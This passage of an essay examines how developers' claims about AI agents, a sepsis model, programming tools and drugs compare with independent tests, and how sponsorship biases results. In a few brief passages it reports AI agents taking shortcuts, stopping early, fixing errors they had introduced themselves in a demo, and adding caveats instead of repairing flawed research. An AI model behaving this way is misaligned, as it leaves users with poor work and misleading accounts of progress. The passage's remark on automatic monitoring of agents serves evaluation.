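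They want evaluators to first state exactly what they are measuring and what a success would imply. In their view, both the browser and the compiler divided opinion because their makers hadn't made this clear enough. Both were very impressive as tests of whether agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined task, but not as software for people to use. A sentence at the top of Lin's post saying that the browser was only a test object would have prevented much of the argument.

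Evaluators should also record when, why and how people stepped in. Kapoor and colleagues don't object to the help itself, but without a record, readers can't tell the agent's work from its helpers', as happened with FastRender's repairs.

Dry runs, or rehearsals before the real test, let evaluators find faults in the harness and in their criteria for success. Cursor could have done one with little effort by having a stranger try to build FastRender from a clean copy. Dry runs also count as attempts, so evaluators should report them. During the test itself, the paper recommends automatic monitoring, for example by a second agent that flags odd behaviour as it happens.

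FastRender shows why they also ask for the cost. Kapoor and colleagues list it at about 3 billion tokens and $10,000 to $50,000, but Lin's post mentions "trillions of tokens", and even at 10 cents per million, a single trillion would cost $100,000. Willison's screenshot shows a harness on one of several machines, which appears to have sent 12.9 billion tokens in 46 hours. The published estimate is therefore probably far too low, and commenters who spoke of millions of dollars may have been closer. Readers can't use a range that wide to judge whether they could afford to do the same thing.

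Finally, evaluators should release their logs, as Kapoor and colleagues did for their own test. Publishing logs doesn't make a run repeatable, but it lets other people check the analysis and look for things the evaluators missed.

Even a perfectly reported test of this kind has limits, which Kapoor and colleagues describe. Nobody can reproduce a run exactly, and two teams may get results that can't be compared even when they set nominally the same task. Such tests are also a bad way to rank models, because two runs of the same model may differ more than two models do. Lin wrote that GPT-5.2 was much better at long autonomous work than Claude Opus 4.5, which he said tended to stop early and take shortcuts. He had watched both at work, but without repeated runs on the same task, his comparison is an informed impression.

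Evaluators with enough resources should supplement a single success with a measure that accounts for effort, such as the success rate for a given budget. Open-ended tasks rarely have a simple pass mark, so someone with the right expertise has to judge the result. By luck, FastRender attracted a former Mozilla engineer and the author of one of its own libraries, but a showcase in a less popular field might go unreviewed for months.

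A task can also get easier between tests, because an agent with internet access may find someone else's solution, and there are more solutions to find every year. The code for both of January's browsers is public, so an agent that builds a browser today may have seen that code in training or be able to look it up. Some of the apparent progress between FastRender and Rašić's browser may come from access to earlier solutions. For a clean comparison, a forecaster would need to give both models a task with no published solution.

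## How earlier AI showcases fared under independent tests

Critics could start checking FastRender the day Cursor announced it. Many earlier showcases got their first good outside test months or years later, after most people had made up their minds. Comparing the developers' numbers with the outside testers' gives some idea of what tends to go wrong and how badly.

When an independent test produces a lower result than the developer reported, the developer's claim may be false. It may also be true but untypical, because the developer tested the system on unusually suitable tasks, users or sites. It may be true under different settings, such as a larger computing budget or another scoring method. Or it may be true, but newer systems have since made both results out of date. These explanations can overlap, and only the first means that the developer got its facts wrong.

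### Different definitions and settings

Epic Systems sells software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic reported an area under the curve, or AUC, of 76% to 83%. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so a model that guesses gets 50%.

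In 2021, Karandeep Singh and his colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on close to 40,000 hospitalizations. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model assigned the higher risk to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and Epic had claimed 76% to 83%. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model raised alerts on nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

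Singh attributed the gap to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. By that standard, a model gets credit for flagging patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis, which doesn't help the doctors. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong, but thought its definition wasn't the one that mattered to hospitals or patients. Epic's claim was therefore true under its own definition, but a hospital that relied on it got much less than it expected.

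Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of more than 800,000 patient visits at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. A test at one hospital, whoever runs it, is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform at another.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed these criticisms, and reported an AUC of 83% to 86% at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems and found an AUC of 82% to 92%. Two of the researchers who confirmed Epic's new number, Singh and first author Andrew Wong, had worked on the critical 2021 study. If the second claim had shrunk as much as the first, the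 AUC would have been 63% to 73%, lower than the result at any site. On the same patients, the old version scored 65% to 84%, so a hospital using it could have got a result close to either Epic's original number or Michigan's.

A model with a good AUC can still give mostly false alarms. When Wong and colleagues set the new version to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged didn't have sepsis.

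The way researchers score the model can matter more than who tests it. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area. When they used each patient's highest score, as medical researchers usually do, the AUC was 86%. When they checked every hour whether the latest scores picked out the patients who would develop sepsis in the next eight hours, it fell to 62%. This 24-point gap, between two results that didn't come from Epic, is larger than the gap between Epic's and Michigan's results. The researchers argue that the usual method overstates the model's performance because it ignores early false alarms in patients who later get sepsis. Wong and colleagues saw a smaller drop, to between 75% and 86%, when they scored individual predictions over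 four hours.

OpenAI's o3 is a simpler example of how different settings can change a score. When OpenAI announced the model in December 2024, its research chief, Mark Chen, said it could get "over 25%" on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the next-best model had scored 2%. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes his full remark, which included the condition "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that OpenAI had let the model use a lot of computing power on each question. After OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, tested it and got about 10%.

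Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing power or different problems. OpenAI may have tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. The choice of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers, and even if all 29 were among the earlier 180, o3 would have scored only 16% on that set. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, found that the public version was a different model. Chen's claim was probably true of the system he described, but customers couldn't buy that system.

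OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the solutions except for 50 that Epoch AI was still finalizing. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement, so many mathematicians who contributed problems hadn't known who was paying. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* adds that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on the material.

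Readers therefore had good reason to wonder whether o3 had seen the answers. The public version's score is mild evidence against large-scale memorization, since a model that had memorized the solutions would probably have scored well above 10%. Epoch AI's funding from OpenAI is less of a worry, because Epoch published a score less than half the one OpenAI had announced.

By the autumn of 2026, another OpenAI model had solved two of the open problems in FrontierMath Erdős, so the lower number was not the limit of AI mathematics.

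### Untypical tasks and users

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, which it presented as a fully autonomous software engineer. It published a benchmark score and a video of Devin doing a paid job from the freelancing site Upwork. A month later Carl Brown, a veteran programmer with a YouTube channel, examined the video and found that Devin hadn't done the advertised job and had fixed errors it had created itself. TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* reports that the person who posted the job then backed him up.

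Devin's benchmark score held up much better than its demo video. Cognition said that Devin could resolve 13.86% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real problems from public software projects, about three times the previous best. Cognition opened Devin to the general public in December at $500 a month. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025), a team at the research lab Answer.AI describes giving it 20 tasks. Fourteen failed, three succeeded and three were inconclusive. At a success rate of 13.86%, Devin would be expected to complete 2.8 of the 20 tasks, so it did about as well as Cognition's number implied. People who were disappointed had expected it to perform as it seemed to in the video.

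*Testing Devin* (2024) describes a similar trial at another company, Liquid AI, where a programmer spent $212 running Devin on 10 tasks. Devin completed one task fully and another partially. Across both trials, it fully completed 4 of 30 tasks, or 13%. The close match with the benchmark is partly luck, because a result from 30 tasks is compatible with any success rate from about 4% to 31%, and Cognition had months to change Devin before the trials. Kapoor and colleagues warn that benchmarks can overstate or understate how well a system performs in real use.

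Answer.AI's tasks weren't typical either. At least six of them involved nbdev or FastHTML, less common programming tools that Answer.AI uses heavily, and Devin failed all six. It succeeded at 3 of the other 14, or 21%, which may be a better guide for a company with more ordinary software. The order of the tasks also mattered, because the first two went well and the team would have published a very positive review if it had stopped there.

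Liquid AI kept its subscription despite the poor result. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), the same programmer writes that Devin became useful once he expected it to do 30% to 50% of a job and he split large tasks into smaller ones. A success rate for whole tasks can leave out the value of this partial work.

GitHub's experiment with Copilot, its AI programming assistant, gave an accurate but far from typical result. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelancers to write a simple web server in JavaScript and gave a random half access to Copilot. Three of the four authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. Among the freelancers who finished, those with Copilot averaged 71 minutes and the others 161, a reduction of 56%. The margin of error was wide, from 21% to 89%.

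METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, ran a trial in 2025 with 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on the large public projects involved (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI.

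The two results are compatible because the studies tested different kinds of work. GitHub's freelancers were starting a small, standard program, and the AI models' training data probably included many like it. METR's programmers worked on their own projects, which they knew in detail and which averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict quality rules. A company that wants a quick prototype should expect something closer to GitHub's result, while METR's was more relevant to a company with a mature product and experienced staff, at least in 2025.

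Other trials mostly fell between the two. Google tested its own tools on 96 of its engineers and found a time saving of about 21%, again with a wide margin of error (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). Google had as much reason as GitHub to want an impressive number, so a developer's tie to the product doesn't guarantee one. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, notes that every later study of a broader population reported a lower figure than GitHub's. The largest peer-reviewed field experiment, at three organizations, found roughly half GitHub's figure.

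The METR trial also showed how unreliable people's impressions can be. Its programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%. But people don't always overestimate the benefit. Participants in GitHub's experiment estimated Copilot's benefit at 35% on average, well below the 56% the researchers measured.

METR's finding of a slowdown soon went out of date. In February, METR (2026) published results from a second trial, begun in August 2025 with newer tools. AI reduced working time by 18% for ten of the original programmers and by 4% for 47 new recruits, but both margins of error include zero.

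METR considers even these numbers probably too low. Some programmers refused to join because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. If participants held back a fifth of their work, and AI would have cut the time on that work by 70%, the time saved across all their work would be 28%, not 18%. METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Selection distorted the result against AI this time, even though no developer was involved.

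A survey can include the people who avoid such trials, but it brings back the problem of self-reports. In May, METR (2026) reported that 349 technical workers gave a median estimate that AI made them three times as fast, and estimated that it made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Working three times as fast saves 67% of the time, far more than the second trial measured. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew how wrong people had been in its first trial. METR could see the public work of two people who claimed at least a tenfold gain, and was confident that both had overstated it.

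### Research questions that outsiders chose

Several developers have presented AI-written papers that passed blind peer review, in which the reviewers don't know who wrote a paper. Sakana, a Japanese company, entered three papers by its AI Scientist in a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored high enough to be accepted. Such a result is true but hard to interpret without knowing how many papers were submitted, since submitting papers takes little effort. Acceptance also depends partly on chance. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, it found that a second round of reviews would have rejected about half of the accepted ones.

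Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used another method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They took the main research question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so that an agent couldn't look up the answer. They gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model usage, extra computing for experiments and internet access. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

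Both agent papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success. The agents had started with sensible ideas, close to those of the original authors, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. When AI reviewers criticized their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach.

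The agents also did the engineering without human help, apart from one bug in the harness. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

A shortage of money doesn't explain the failures. Buntz (2026) reports in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* that the agents spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their allowance. To check whether the harness was to blame, the team repeated one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. That agent had most of the same problems, although it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

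The evaluators disclosed their own leanings. Members of the core team are known for arguing that AI is unlikely to improve itself into a runaway superintelligence soon, and one member had co-authored one of the original papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. However, the team gave the agents an extra day and asked for a clearer rewrite, and it published the reviews, along with the logs for one of the two questions. In their essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers say they would like future core teams to include "adversarial collaborators", people who expect a different result.

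Two papers are a very small sample. A reader who started out considering every success rate equally likely would lower their average estimate from 50% to 25% after two failures, which still allows for many successes. The low scores and similar mistakes justify a somewhat larger drop, but only for this kind of open-ended project and these models. Newer models have since come out, and the team couldn't test Anthropic's Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Readers have less reason to doubt the finding that agents can handle the engineering, since it went against what most of the collaborators expected.

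The result is compatible with what developers have said about AI research. In July, for example, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the final training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Such work often has a clear score to improve, and Kirgis and colleagues agree that agents do well on tasks of that kind. OpenAI's claim may well be true, but the work it describes isn't typical of research in which someone must first decide what is worth measuring.

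### Claims that held

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers shouldn't be able to forge. The attack effectively halves the strength of a key, so one that should take 2^128 steps to break would take 2^64. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and its designers had more reason than anyone to look for a mistake in the attack. Ivezic reports that they withdrew HAWK the next day, after which Anthropic's role in announcing the attack hardly mattered to anyone judging it.

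In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances in the plane, and its proof also held up. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the maximum was about n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C, where the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. The model showed that more pairs are possible.

The first outside praise was weaker evidence than it looked. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) quotes the number theorist Arul Shankar, who credited AI models with "original ingenious ideas", but the quotation came from OpenAI's announcement, which was unlikely to include a mathematician who had found a mistake. Gowers's endorsement and the later Lean version are much better reasons to believe the result.

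Physics World reports that in the same month Liam Price, an amateur outside OpenAI, gave the publicly available GPT-5.4 Pro another Erdős problem, which people had worked on for 60 years. He got a correct proof less than a page long. This is better evidence of what an ordinary user might achieve than a second result from OpenAI would have been, but it doesn't show how often such attempts fail.

The table brings the cases together.

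| Claim | Outside test | Developer's result | Outside result | Reason for any gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's first sepsis model is accurate | Michigan's 2021 study | AUC of 76–83% | 63% | Definition and timing of sepsis | True under other settings |
| Epic's second model is accurate | Wong and colleagues | 83–86% | 82–92% | None, with the usual scoring | Held |
| Devin completed an Upwork job | Brown's review of the video | Job done | Job not done | Devin did different work | False |
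| Devin resolves real software problems | Answer.AI's 20 tasks | 13.86% | 15% | No real gap, but different tasks | Roughly held |
| o3 solves FrontierMath problems | Epoch AI's run | Over 25% | About 10% | More computing, a different model | True under other settings, soon surpassed |
| Copilot speeds up programming | METR's 2025 trial | 56% less time | 19% more time | Simple task, different users and tools | True but untypical |
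| AI can write publishable research | Shadow evaluations | 1 of Sakana's 3 papers passed | 0 of 2 | Harder questions, expert graders | True but untypical |
| Claude weakened HAWK | HAWK's designers | Key strength halved | Designers withdrew HAWK | None | Held |
| OpenAI's AI disproved the distance conjecture | Mathematicians and Lean | Disproved | Disproved | None | Held |

METR's slowdown would get a verdict of its own, "true and soon surpassed", if the table also judged the outside tests.

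### Why debunkings give no clean failure rate

About half of the developers' claims in these rows failed an outside test, but developers' claims in general may fail less often. These are famous cases, and people seldom pay much attention when a product does what its maker said it would.

Publicized tests can make developers' claims look less reliable than they are if outsiders are more likely to test and publicize the bad ones. In a made-up example, developers make 100 testable claims in a year, and 20 are badly wrong. Outsiders test and publicize 80% of those 20 but only 10% of the other 80. The public then hears about 16 failures and 8 confirmations, so the failure rate appears to be 67% when it is really 20%.

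News coverage can also exaggerate how badly a system did in independent tests. TweakTown reported in a headline that Devin failed 85% of its tasks, but Answer.AI counted 14 failures in 20, or 70%. The 85% figure includes three inconclusive tasks, one of which was to set up something that the hosting service didn't support. No human engineer could have done that task either, though Devin still deserved criticism for spending more than a day on it instead of noticing the problem.

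Other selection effects hide failures. Michigan's study of Epic's first model came out three years after the model's release, when hundreds of hospitals were already using it. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily test its claim about how many weeks GPT-5.6 Sol saved its researchers, so the claim is unlikely to be debunked even if it is wrong. Customers who have paid for a disappointing product may prefer not to say so publicly.

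A disproportionate share of the confirmed results come from fields where checking is quick. Experts can examine a disproof or an attack on a signature scheme within days, and many are eager to try. A fair test of a medical model or a programming tool can take months and a large budget. The HAWK and distance results were also existence claims, while most of the figures that fell under independent testing measured average performance. Comparing the two groups is therefore a poor way to decide which developers to trust.

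There is also no agreed definition of a failure. A hospital manager could reasonably say that Epic's first claim failed, but Singh, who led the study that made the claim notorious, thought Epic's analysis was correct on its own terms. Whether o3 counts as a failure depends on whether Chen's condition about computing was part of the claim.

To measure the failure rate, someone would have to choose the claims before knowing how they turned out. They could pick 50 numerical claims at random from a year of product announcements, decide in advance how large a gap between the claimed and tested results counts as a failure, test all 50 and publish every result. Even then, 10 failures would be compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 34%.

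## How much sponsorship changes results in medicine and education

Medicine has much better data than AI for measuring the sponsorship effect, which is the difference in reported results between studies that a product's maker paid for and other studies of the same product. There are thousands of drug trials with similar formats, and most have a disclosed funder. Researchers have spent about 25 years sorting these trials by funder, and according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, a single 2017 review drew on comparisons of more than 8,000 of them.

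### Drug trials sorted by funder

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical evidence, combined 75 papers. It found that company-sponsored studies reported favourable results for the sponsor's product 27% more often than other studies did, with a margin of error from 17% to 37%. At that rate, if 50 in every 100 independent trials favoured a drug, 63 or 64 in every 100 company trials would. Company studies also reached favourable conclusions 34% more often, though the reviewers rated that evidence as weaker.

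These figures show how often studies favour a product, but not how much they exaggerate the benefit. Nineteen of the papers compared the size of the benefit, but in such different ways that the reviewers couldn't combine the results. The combined figures may also be a little too high, because a paper that finds bias in drug research is probably easier to publish than one that finds none.

A company's conclusions deserve more suspicion than its data. In the Cochrane review, results and conclusions agreed 17% less often in company studies. *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* (2003) examined 370 trials and found that 51% of those with commercial funding recommended the new drug as the treatment of choice, compared with 16% of those with non-profit funding. A large gap remained after adjustment for the drug's effectiveness and side effects, so the commercial trials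 seem to have drawn more favorable conclusions from similar data. Readers can avoid this part of the problem by reading the results and ignoring the conclusion. Similarly, they would have done better to read Lin's post about Cursor's browser than his chief executive's.

The usual checks on a trial's quality don't reveal the sponsorship effect. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between company-funded studies and others in how researchers assigned patients to treatments, kept track of them or chose which outcomes to report. Company-funded studies did better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment. The reviewers concluded that these checks don't detect an existing industry bias, which raises the question of whether funding itself should count as a bias.

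### Separating the sponsor from the drug

The raw comparison has a serious weakness because companies choose which drugs to test. Suppose half of all drugs work, and an honest trial gives a favourable result for 80% of those that work and 20% of those that don't. Independent trials will then be favourable 50% of the time, and a favourable result will have a likelihood ratio of 4. Company trials, which are favourable 27% more often, will be favourable 63.5% of the time.

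The companies could reach that figure with honest trials by picking better drugs, so that 72.5% of those they tested worked. The likelihood ratio would still be 4, and readers would have no reason to discount the results. The companies could also reach it by testing the same mix of drugs as everyone else and getting favourable results for 47% of those that don't work, which would reduce the likelihood ratio to 1.7. Readers can't tell from the Cochrane figure which of these is closer to the truth.

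*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials of the same drugs under different sponsors. For example, the drug company Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and paid for a series of trials against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. With so few trials, a gap at least that wide in Wyeth's favour would occur about one time in eight even if funding made no difference, so Oostrom needed many such comparisons.

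In trials of the antidepressant paroxetine that its maker sponsored, an average of 47% of patients on the drug responded to treatment, compared with 31% on a placebo, a difference of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, a difference of 2 points. Sponsorship therefore added 14 points to paroxetine's apparent advantage.

Oostrom applied the same logic to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. On average, a drug's advantage was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its maker was involved, with a margin of error from 0.07 to 0.27. (A standard deviation measures how widely results vary.) That increase is about half the average advantage of 0.35 over the placebo, or over the least effective drug if there was no placebo.

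The estimate falls to about 0.14 when Oostrom adjusts for how long each drug had been on the market, and to 0.10, a third of the average advantage, when larger trials get more weight. The antidepressants account for most of the effect. For antipsychotics alone, the estimate is 0.09, with a margin of error that includes zero.

Oostrom also found that companies test more effective drugs and choose weaker competitors to test them against. Both choices make company trials look better in a raw comparison, but neither can affect a comparison between identical pairs of drugs. Her result is therefore much better evidence that sponsorship itself matters, though sponsored trials could still differ in ways she couldn't observe, such as how closely doctors monitored the patients.

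Oostrom's estimate of the sponsorship effect was larger when all the money came from industry. It was 83% of the average advantage when she could compare only one company's trials with another's, and 39% when she could compare company trials with trials by governments or universities. This makes sense, because each company wants its own drug to win, while a university may have no preference. But the estimates are imprecise, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

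### Unpublished trials and registration

Most of the sponsorship effect may come from trials going unpublished. Oostrom had data on 77 unpublished trials, and adding them to the published ones reduced the effect by 20%. Many more must be missing, because her data included results for only 23% of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010.

She therefore tried two rougher corrections. If each unpublished trial she could see represents four that took place, the effect falls by about 50%. If every trial in her data represents four, and the missing ones resemble the unpublished ones she could see, it falls by about 90%. The range is wide because nobody knows what the missing trials found. Differences in trial design that she could measure, such as dose, length and patients' age, explained only 4% of the effect, but the margin of error extends to 45%.

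If unpublished trials cause the problem, making companies register their trials in advance should reduce it. Leading medical journals began to require registration in 2005. The sponsorship effect was 0.22 standard deviations among trials published up to then and 0.07 among later ones. Among registered trials, it was close to zero. However, a US law passed in 2007 also required companies to report results, and attitudes to openness were changing, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Only 12% of Oostrom's sample was registered, and the difference between registered and unregistered trials is of borderline statistical significance.

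Even when bias accounts for half of a drug's measured advantage, correcting for it can change few approval decisions. Oostrom roughly estimated that if regulators subtracted 0.17 standard deviations from the measured benefit of each drug in her sample, the share approved would drop from 77% to 70%, or two drugs out of 30.

### Investigators' own ties

Researchers can also have financial ties to a drug's manufacturer, whoever funds the trial. In *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* (2017), Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues took a random sample of 195 drug studies published in 2013 and checked whether the first and last authors had ties to the manufacturer, such as consulting payments, speakers' fees, travel money, jobs or shares. By their counts, 78% of the studies with such ties were positive, compared with 52% of the rest.

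The paper reports this difference as an odds ratio, which makes it sound larger. A rate of 78% is odds of about 3.6 to 1 and a rate of 52% is odds of about 1.1 to 1, so the odds ratio is 3.2. Adjusting for who funded each study raises the ratio to 3.6. A reader who took the ratio to mean that a tie triples the chance of a positive result would discount such results far too much.

Earlier studies of investigators' ties had disagreed, partly because researchers with ties tend to work on industry-funded trials, as an accompanying editorial, *The ties that bind*, points out. Ahn and colleagues could separate the two statistically, but they had little data on researchers with ties who worked on trials without industry money. For such trials the odds ratio was 2.5, with a confidence interval of 0.4 to 15, which is too wide to show whether ties were associated with different results. These researchers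 are the closest medical counterpart to an academic who gets free access to an AI model and studies it with a public grant, so the research provides little guidance about that case.

The study also can't show that ties cause positive results, because companies may hire researchers who are good at spotting drugs that work or who already believe in the drug. Of the 231 lead authors with ties, 34 (15%) had not declared them in the paper, although the journal had given them the chance.

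Sponsored studies don't always report bigger benefits. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combined 49 animal studies of statins, a class of heart drugs, and found larger effects in the studies without industry money. A company may want accurate results from animal studies because it is deciding whether to spend millions on human trials. Even so, 18 of the 19 studies with industry money favoured the drug in their conclusions, compared with 21 of the 28 without it.

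### The developer effect in education

Schools buy reading and mathematics programmes from companies that often pay for the research on them. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared studies of the same programme, much as Oostrom compared trials of the same drugs. The studies came from the What Works Clearinghouse, which the US Department of Education keeps to help schools choose programmes. When the developer had carried out or paid for the study, the average effect was 1.7 times as large as in independent studies.

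A programme that raises scores by 0.10 standard deviations in independent studies would therefore raise them by 0.17 in the developer's own. Reducing the developer's figure by about 41%, not 70%, gives the independent one.

The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research* describes an early draft of the analysis, which covered 96 independent studies and 73 with a link to the developer. Only 18 programmes had studies of both kinds, and for those the developers' results were about 80% higher. That is a small sample, and the delivery of a school programme varies more than that of a pill. A developer may train teachers better than a school district would, in which case some of the extra benefit is real but hard for other schools to get.

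Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers withhold disappointing results. An independent researcher usually has a grant from a government or foundation that expects a report whatever the result, while a developer can keep the report to itself. Rebecca Wolf, the lead author, suspects that developers call a failed trial a "pilot" and leave it unpublished. She doesn't think most of them are dishonest, and told The Hechinger Report that they believe in their products and want a study that "puts the best face forward".

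Some studies also bias their results by excluding students from only one group. Timothy Shanahan, a reading specialist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, recalled one that excluded struggling readers who hadn't finished the programme but kept similar readers in the comparison group. Suppose 100 students take a programme that has no effect, and 80 of them score 60 on the final test while 20 score 40. Their average is 56, the same as that of a similar comparison group. If the developer drops the 20 weak readers from the programme's results, the average rises to 60, and the programme appears to raise scores by four points. An AI developer would make the same mistake by leaving out runs that crashed, if crashes were more common on hard tasks.

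### Tests that the developer wrote

A developer can also influence the result by writing the test. A vocabulary programme might teach 50 unusual words and then test children on those words, which the comparison group never saw. *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes*, a research summary from the Best Evidence Encyclopedia, describes an analysis of 645 education studies in which effects were roughly twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent ones. Effects were also about twice as large in small trials as in large ones, and in published articles as in unpublished documents.

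Betsy Wolf and Erica Harbatkin (2023) returned to the What Works Clearinghouse to look for an explanation. Their sample included 373 studies with 1,553 effect sizes, according to EdCentral. They found larger effects on tests made by people who might have a stake in the programme than on independent tests. Better research methods, more careful teaching and different students didn't explain the gap. The two kinds of test seemed to measure largely different things.

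This makes it hard to correct a developer's result by simply dividing it by two, because the developer's test and an independent test don't measure the same skill. Children may have learned the 50 words perfectly and be no better at reading, or the words may help them in ways that a broad reading test can't detect. A good score on the developer's test is better treated as strong evidence for a narrow claim and weak evidence for a broad one. Epic's definition of sepsis caused the same problem for its first model.

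In *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, Gilbert and Soland (2026) found a smaller gap but still couldn't explain most of it. They examined students' answers to individual questions in 32 randomized trials. Effects were 0.14 standard deviations larger on the researchers' own tests than on independent ones. Programmes whose benefits were concentrated in certain questions tended to show larger effects overall, but this accounted for only about 15% of the gap. Gilbert and Soland also cite a trial in which removing a single question reduced the effect by 40%. If an AI developer publishes a score for each task in a benchmark, readers can check whether the overall result depends on a few tasks.

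Developers' studies often use tests the developers wrote, so the gaps overlap. A reader who divides a result by 1.7 because the developer paid for the study and then by 2 because it wrote the test is probably correcting for some of the same bias twice.

### From chosen sites to everywhere else

A study can be honest, complete and well designed and still overestimate the effect in other places. The best evidence on whether a result recurs with other users, tasks, budgets or sites comes from Opower, a company that mails people reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'.

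In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) analysed 111 randomized trials of home energy reports, covering 8.6 million American households. He used detailed data on 508,000 households from the first ten trials to predict the average saving in the next 101, adjusting for differences between the customers. The predictions were still too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, which is between a fifth and a third of the saving of around 2% of energy use that news reports had led people to expect. In a nationwide programme, the error would amount to $560 million to $920 million of electricity.

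This could happen without anyone hiding or distorting anything. Electricity companies in richer and more environmentally minded areas adopted the programme sooner, and their customers responded to it more. Many companies also sensibly started with the households that used the most energy, which had the most to save, and added others later. Starting there made the early results a poor guide to the later ones.

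The first academic test of the idea was even less typical. Researchers hung the comparisons by hand on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb, and the effects were three to six times as large as in Opower's first ten trials. Showcases such as Carlini's compiler are more like this test than the 111 trials, because an expert gave one small project a lot of attention.

Allcott also gives a more worrying example from surgery. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation to clear the main artery in the neck. Only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates could take part. The operation did well, and its use nearly doubled. Later research found that death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, and that drugs might have been better for some of their patients. The trials had measured how well the operation worked when highly skilled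 people performed it, just as a developer does when its own engineers run the model.

Selection can lower a result too. Allcott notes that organizations willing to test a new programme may already have other good ones, which leaves less room for improvement. Similarly, AI may have had little to add in METR's 2025 trial because the programmers already knew their projects so well.

The early trials are still useful evidence. Allcott found that trial results from other sites were a better guide to a new site than non-experimental estimates from the site itself. This suggests that a good trial of an AI tool at another company may be more informative than a firm's own impression that its staff have sped up.

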